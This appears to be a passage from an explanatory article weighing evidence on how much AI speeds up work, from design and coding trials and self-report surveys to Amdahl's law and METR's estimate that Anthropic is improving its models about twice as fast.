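More people are willing to work without AI when the tasks are short and aren't part of their own job. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into designs for apps and websites. The study randomly assigned half of its 50 product designers and half of its 50 product managers to use Figma Make, and the rest to edit the designs by hand.

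Everyone had the same three tasks in a mock social media app: convert a screen to dark mode, add an option to a menu, and make a comment panel appear when someone clicked an icon. A moderator stopped the clock only after checking that the design matched a reference image. Among people who completed the tasks, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time, a speed-up of 1.25x.

Most of the gain came from product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Designers saved time only on the most complex one, and their total saving wasn't statistically significant. With 25 designers in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the pattern fits METR's first trial, where experts working on familiar material gained little or nothing. Becker and colleagues also note that less experienced workers benefited more in most existing studies.

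Counting only people who completed the tasks can make AI seem to speed up work when it doesn't. Suppose five people in each group would need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, with or without AI, but the slowest person with AI gives up. The average is 30 minutes without AI and 25 minutes with it, so AI seems to save 17% of the time. If more of the slow people gave up without AI, the bias would make AI look less helpful than it is.

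All four researchers work at Figma, which sells the tool. As a precaution, an outside research firm ran the sessions and recruited participants who had never worked for Figma. But Figma's team chose the tasks, with advice from professional designers, and revised the experiment several times after trying it out internally. A competitor might have picked tasks that suited the tool less well. The tasks were also unusually well defined, because a reference image showed exactly what the finished design should look like, and deciding that is a large part of ordinary design work.

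The trial also measured something slightly different from METR's. Figma told participants in the AI group to start with the tool, while METR's developers could decide for each job whether to use AI. People who can choose should do at least as well as people who have to use the tool, provided they know when it helps, but METR's first trial suggests that they often don't know.

### What people report about their own speed

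Surveys are much cheaper than experiments and usually show larger speed-ups. In November 2026 OpenAI published a survey of scientists who had received free access to ChatGPT over the summer. The scientists estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). OpenAI had no comparison group of scientists working without ChatGPT.

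Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports on a survey of 251 scientists, who estimated that programming would have taken about three times as long without AI and coming up with ideas about twice as long. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting the AI's answers. The scientists had chosen to join the program, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most of their colleagues.

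The developers METR studied believed AI had sped them up by 1.25x, but the measured figure was 0.84x, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the scientists overestimated by the same factor, their 2x would really be about 1.3x. There is no particular reason to expect an error of exactly that size, since the scientists used newer models and did different work, but a self-reported 2x is compatible with a much smaller gain.

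Even a scientist with perfect judgment could give a misleading answer, because AI changes which tasks people take on. EconoTimes describes a museum team that used AI to make a three-dimensional model of a butterfly. Suppose this took two days and would have taken 20 by hand. The team could truthfully report a 10x speed-up. But if they would never have spent 20 days on the model, AI didn't save them 18 days. Instead, they spent two days making a model they wouldn't otherwise have made.

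For this reason, METR distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. METR's engineer, who writes documents and pull requests, had a speed-up of 1.33x on the old tasks and 1.5x after using the saved time for four more pull requests. The increase in value can be smaller than either speed-up. If each extra pull request is worth half as much as an original task, the day's output is worth 1.25 times as much as before.

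In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt that the increase is so large. The answers also don't measure how much faster people work, because someone could produce twice the value by choosing better tasks without doing any of them faster.

Reports from inside AI companies are even harder to judge. Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the strongest internal model. METR, in an assessment of the company quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called such reports of dramatic uplift "challenging to interpret". At OpenAI, according to TechRadar, testing experimental tools used to take researchers several days and now takes one. That would be a speed-up of 3x or more on those jobs, but it may not show whether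 researchers do the rest of their work any faster.

Records of what people did with AI avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. METR's *Notes* describe how Amy Deng estimated the gains of METR's technical staff from 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code. Deng treats the result as an upper bound. Transcripts show what the agent did, but not whether anyone would have done the same work by hand or how much time people spent on it outside the conversation.

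None of these speed-ups accounts for the cost of the AI. TechRadar reports that median spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers reached an estimated $2,400 a day in October 2026, and that the heaviest users spent $23,000 or more. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, $2,400 would buy 16 hours of human work. A researcher who spent that much on AI to finish three eight-hour days of work in one day would therefore save time but no money.

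## How much of the time saved on tasks reaches the whole project?

When AI speeds up only part of the work, the whole project speeds up by less than that part does. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half spent programming and half spent talking to users, waiting for experiments and deciding what to build. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the 50 hours of programming become 5 and the project takes 55 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. Even if the programming took no time, the other 50 hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 2x.

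For the general case, let $f$ be the share of the original time that AI speeds up and $s$ the speed-up on that share. The rest of the work still takes $1-f$ of the original time and the faster part takes $f/s$, so:

$$\text{project speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only slightly if much of it has to run in sequence.

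| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2x on that share | 10x on that share | Unlimited speed on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.7x | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 6.9x | 20x |

Once AI does half of a project's work ten times faster, speeding up that half further saves very little more time on the whole project. Extending the same 10x speed-up to 80% of the work nearly doubles the project's overall speed-up.

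It's easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. The speed-up $s$ should be the assisted one, 3x in the running example, not the AI's own 12x. If such problems make up half of a project, the project speed-up is 1.5x, but using 12x would give 1.8x. The share $f$ has to be the share from before the team had AI. With AI, programming takes only 5 of the 55 hours, or 9%, and using that figure would give a project speed-up of 1.1x.

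### When the formula misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that the team does the same tasks as before, one after another, and that AI doesn't change the rest of the project. If one person programs for 50 hours while a colleague interviews users for the same 50 hours, the project takes 50 hours, and faster programming doesn't shorten it.

The limit can also be too low, because a team may reorganize its work around the AI. If 20 of the 50 non-programming hours go to meetings between programmers, and one programmer with AI can do the work of all of them, those meetings are no longer needed. The project then takes 35 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 2.9x, which is above the supposed maximum of 2x.

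Speeding up one step of a project can create a queue at another. Suppose a team writes 10 code changes a week and its reviewers can handle 12. If the team writes 30 a week with AI, only 12 get through review. Output rises by 20% although writing is 3x faster, and the queue grows by 18 changes every week.

People also do more of a task when AI makes it faster, as METR's engineer did with pull requests. If the team finishes its project in 55 hours and spends the next 45 on more programming with AI, it will have done in 100 hours what would take 550 by hand, an apparent speed-up of 5.5x. But the original project still took 55 hours, so its speed-up is only 1.8x.

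### Twice as many code changes at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

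AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is 1.46x. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more. Some of that later gain could be reverse causation, since developers who write more code also use more AI. Two methods that compared adopters only with coworkers who hadn't yet started put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

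The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But none of the researchers' checks measures how much the added code accomplished.

Meanwhile, a queue formed at code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. It coped mostly by letting software do the reviewing:

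| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Even so, the time from first commit to merge went up. After the target came in, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 22% longer than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. A project that needs 20 changes made one after another could therefore finish later, even while the company merges twice as many changes a month.

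Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes after they started using AI, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against problems that build up slowly. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools and pushed hard for their use, so the researchers see their results as an upper bound for other companies.

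A large increase in coding can lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the versions of software that developers make available to users, by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding as before (2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases).

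Amdahl's law would give the same result if coding had taken up 36% of the time before AI. But developers may also have put more into each release, which benefits users, or written programs they never released, which doesn't. We can't tell from the two percentages how much of each happened.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported a larger increase, with its contributors merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagree.

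This much code is hard to explain with Amdahl's law. If coding was half of the job and every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, researchers could at most have doubled their code, however fast the AI was. A similar point comes up in the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note. So either coding was much more than half of the job, or researchers now write a lot of code they would previously have done without.

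Economists often allow for such changes by multiplying the two kinds of work, each raised to the power of its original share:

$$\text{output} = \text{code}^{\,f} \times \text{other work}^{\,1-f}$$

If coding was half of the job and the other work stays the same, writing eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding was a quarter of the job, output rises only 1.7x. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same purpose, the amount of useful code rises only fourfold, and output in the first case rises 2x instead of 2.8x.

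### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR also worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how fast the company's models were improving, which is closer to what the research is for. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code counts and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a little information it considered too sensitive.

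METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

That interval reflects only one way of analyzing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x with other choices. METR also bases its overall judgment on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

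METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this share very uncertain. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7x. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

The 12x gain that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report's use of a staff survey for similar reasons, including the sample size and the framing of the questions.

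Still, 12x and 1.9x could both be right. If staff were thinking of the tasks they do with AI, and those tasks used to take up 52% of the time, then by Amdahl's law a 12x speedup on the tasks gives a 1.9x speedup overall. Diminishing returns could also explain part of the gap. If progress grows with the square root of research effort, for example, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. METR says diminishing returns and the dependence on compute were reasons to find a large acceleration surprising.

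### Does Anthropic's own estimate disagree?

Anthropic's published estimates were lower. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September, according to thezvi, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. The report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. Infobae explains that METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

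The August statement and METR's 1.9x have different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the recent rate of progress with an earlier one, when Anthropic's researchers already had AI. Suppose AI made research 1.2x as fast in the earlier period and has since raised the pace by a further factor of 1.7. Research is then 2.0x as fast as it would be without AI. If AI made no difference in the earlier period, research is only 1.7x as fast. So the benchmark trend is compatible with a total speedup above or below Anthropic's twofold threshold.

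The dates also differ, since the August report covered models from mid-July and METR's data run into the autumn. But METR didn't fully accept the August statement even for mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

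Anthropic was also less sure in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of the August report had a central estimate just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. Data like these are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97x from 2x, so describing the speedup as "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "not yet two".

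### Reasons to doubt the twofold figure

The acceleration was weaker when METR included models from all developers, at 1.4x instead of 1.9x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

A change in training methods could also look like AI speeding up research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. METR's earlier period probably includes both reasoning models and other models. Suppose Anthropic's progress doubled in speed halfway through that period and has stayed at that speed since. The average for the period would be 1.5 times the initial rate, so the later rate would look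 like a 1.3x acceleration. METR lists an unusually slow start as one reason its estimate may be too high.

The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that only Anthropic and METR have seen, so outsiders can't test much of the evidence. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate didn't otherwise change.

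Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

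Even if the 1.9x figure is accurate, it applies only to tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. But METR's estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would hold back progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Amdahl's law suggests that making the AI faster wouldn't add much by itself. If Anthropic's AI really does 52% of the work 12 times faster, unlimited speed on that work would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.9x to 2.1x. If the AI did 80% of the work at that same 12x speed, the overall speed-up would be 3.8x. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI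 helps mainly as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that it would soon do more of the research on its own.
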